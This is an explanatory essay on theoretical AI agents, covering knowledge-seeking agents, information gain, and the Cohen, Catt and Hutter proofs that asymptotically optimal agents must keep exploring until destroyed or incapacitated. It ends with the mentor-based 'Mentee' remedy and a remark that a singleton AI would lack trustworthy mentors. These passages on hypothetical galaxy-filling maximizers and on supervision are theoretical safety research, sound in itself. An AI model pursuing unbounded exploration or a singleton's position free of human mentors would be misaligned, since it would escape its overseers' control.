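Computer scientists have defined agents whose only goal is knowledge. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* proposed one that aims to explore its whole world as well as possible. It has no other reward, so unlike a paperclip maximizer, it never has to give up exploration for production.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) compares two versions. An entropy-seeking agent wants observations that it can't predict. An information-seeking agent wants observations that will change its beliefs about how the world works. For a single experiment with possible results *e*, and theories *h* that might be true, the expected information gain is

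Σ P(*h*) × P(*e* | *h*) × log₂(P(*e* | *h*)/P(*e*))

The sum runs over all the theories and results, and is in bits. It measures only how far the agent expects its beliefs to move. Unlike the formula for the value of information, it contains no utilities or actions that the result might affect.

Some simple cases show how differently the three kinds of agent would choose:

| Experiment | Entropy-seeker | Information-seeker | Paperclip maximizer |
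|---|---|---|---|
| Tossing a coin known to be fair | 1 bit | nothing | nothing |
| Deciding for certain between two equally likely theories that have no practical use | 1 bit | 1 bit | nothing |
| Doing the same experiment again | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Testing the new production method that has a 1% chance of making 50% more paperclips | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0.5% of output |

The entropy-seeker could toss coins forever, because it can never predict the next toss. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) showed that the information-seeker doesn't treat such noise as information. The information-seeker also learns to predict the results of actions it never takes. A paperclip maximizer would learn about such actions only when one of them might be the best way to make paperclips.

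In the table, the information-seeker values the useless theories more than 12 times as highly as the new factory. Someone who hopes for a universe full of science should prefer this agent, or one like it, to the maximizer. However, it values learning the exact age of a star as highly as learning a law of nature if both resolve the same number of bits of uncertainty, so it might fill the galaxy with surveys that most scientists would find dull.

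Even the information-seeker can run out of things to learn. If it begins with 1,024 equally likely theories, it can gain at most 10 bits by finding out which is true, and after that no experiment has any value to it. More generally, its total expected gain can't exceed its initial uncertainty, which may be enormous but is often finite. It would not turn to mathematics either, because the definition describes an ideal agent that already knows everything its theories imply and so learns nothing from a theorem. A real machine would have to work theorems out, and would need a different definition to value them.

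### A guarantee that leads to destruction

A paperclip maximizer might also explore forever to be certain that it hasn't missed a better method. Rothschild showed that an agent that makes the best decision at every step can still settle permanently on the wrong option. Computer scientists have therefore looked for agents that will eventually learn the best course of action, whatever world they are in.

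*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presented a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, which nobody had previously known to be possible. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and cares less about later rewards. Strong asymptotic optimality means that, in every world a computer could simulate, the agent's expected rewards come arbitrarily close to the best it could get from its present position. The agent explores more often when it expects to gain more information.

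A year later they showed what the guarantee costs. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that for any event whatever, such an agent will either make it happen or lose all real opportunity to do so. One such event is the agent's own destruction. The proof assumes that the real world doesn't offer nearly perfect rewards forever, and goes roughly as follows:

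1. Choose any plan that a computer could carry out, and any recognizable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent tries the plan in that situation only a limited number of times, say 50.
2. Imagine a second world that is exactly like the real one until someone tries the plan for the 51st time. After that, every reward is perfect.
3. The agent never makes the 51st attempt, so it can't tell which world it is in. In the second world it falls short of the best possible rewards forever, which breaks the guarantee.
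4. The agent must therefore try every such plan again and again without end.
5. If one of those plans has at least some fixed chance *ε* of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving *n* attempts is at most (1 − *ε*)^*n*, which shrinks toward zero.

With a one in a million chance of destruction per attempt, the agent would have a 37% chance of surviving a million attempts and less than a 0.005% chance of surviving ten million. It can avoid eventual destruction only by losing the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. This would severely limit an agent acting in the real world, because almost any useful power can also cause harm. They compare incapacitation to a mental hospital keeping pens away from its patients.

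One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful every day, but he thought it unlikely and never jumped, whereas an agent with the guarantee would have to.

The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because an agent that has fallen into a trap counts as optimal if nothing it could do from there would help. Exploration can still keep getting rarer, as it does for the 2019 agent, which never stops exploring but does so with a probability that falls toward zero. Its research would therefore continue forever as a shrinking share of its activity, and would still eventually be fatal.

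An agent that maximizes its expected reward has no such guarantee and can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it never starts giving rewards. The agent discounts rewards by 10% per step. Pressing the second button once at the start and giving up if it fails is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so some exploration is worthwhile. If the agent tries the second button at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will never give a reward rises to about 99%. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent should go back to the first button for good, even though the second may still start giving rewards later.

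The paperclip maximizer would be in a similar position late in its search, and its finite stock would in any case prevent it from trying every plan forever.

The theorem covers agents that treat every computable world as possible, including worlds whose laws change tomorrow. In a discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader asked whether the result mattered to someone who knew that the laws of physics would stay the same. The reply was that nobody can be more than fairly sure of this, and that ordinary kinds of uncertainty force the same choice. An agent must either give up some knowledge, and perhaps some good plans with it, or eventually destroy itself.

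Cohen and colleagues recommend avoiding this by having a trusted mentor do the exploring. Their agent, Mentee, hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more, and in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor. Human operators could mentor an AI they supervise. A singleton would have only its own copies as mentors, and they would know no more than it did about which experiments were safe.
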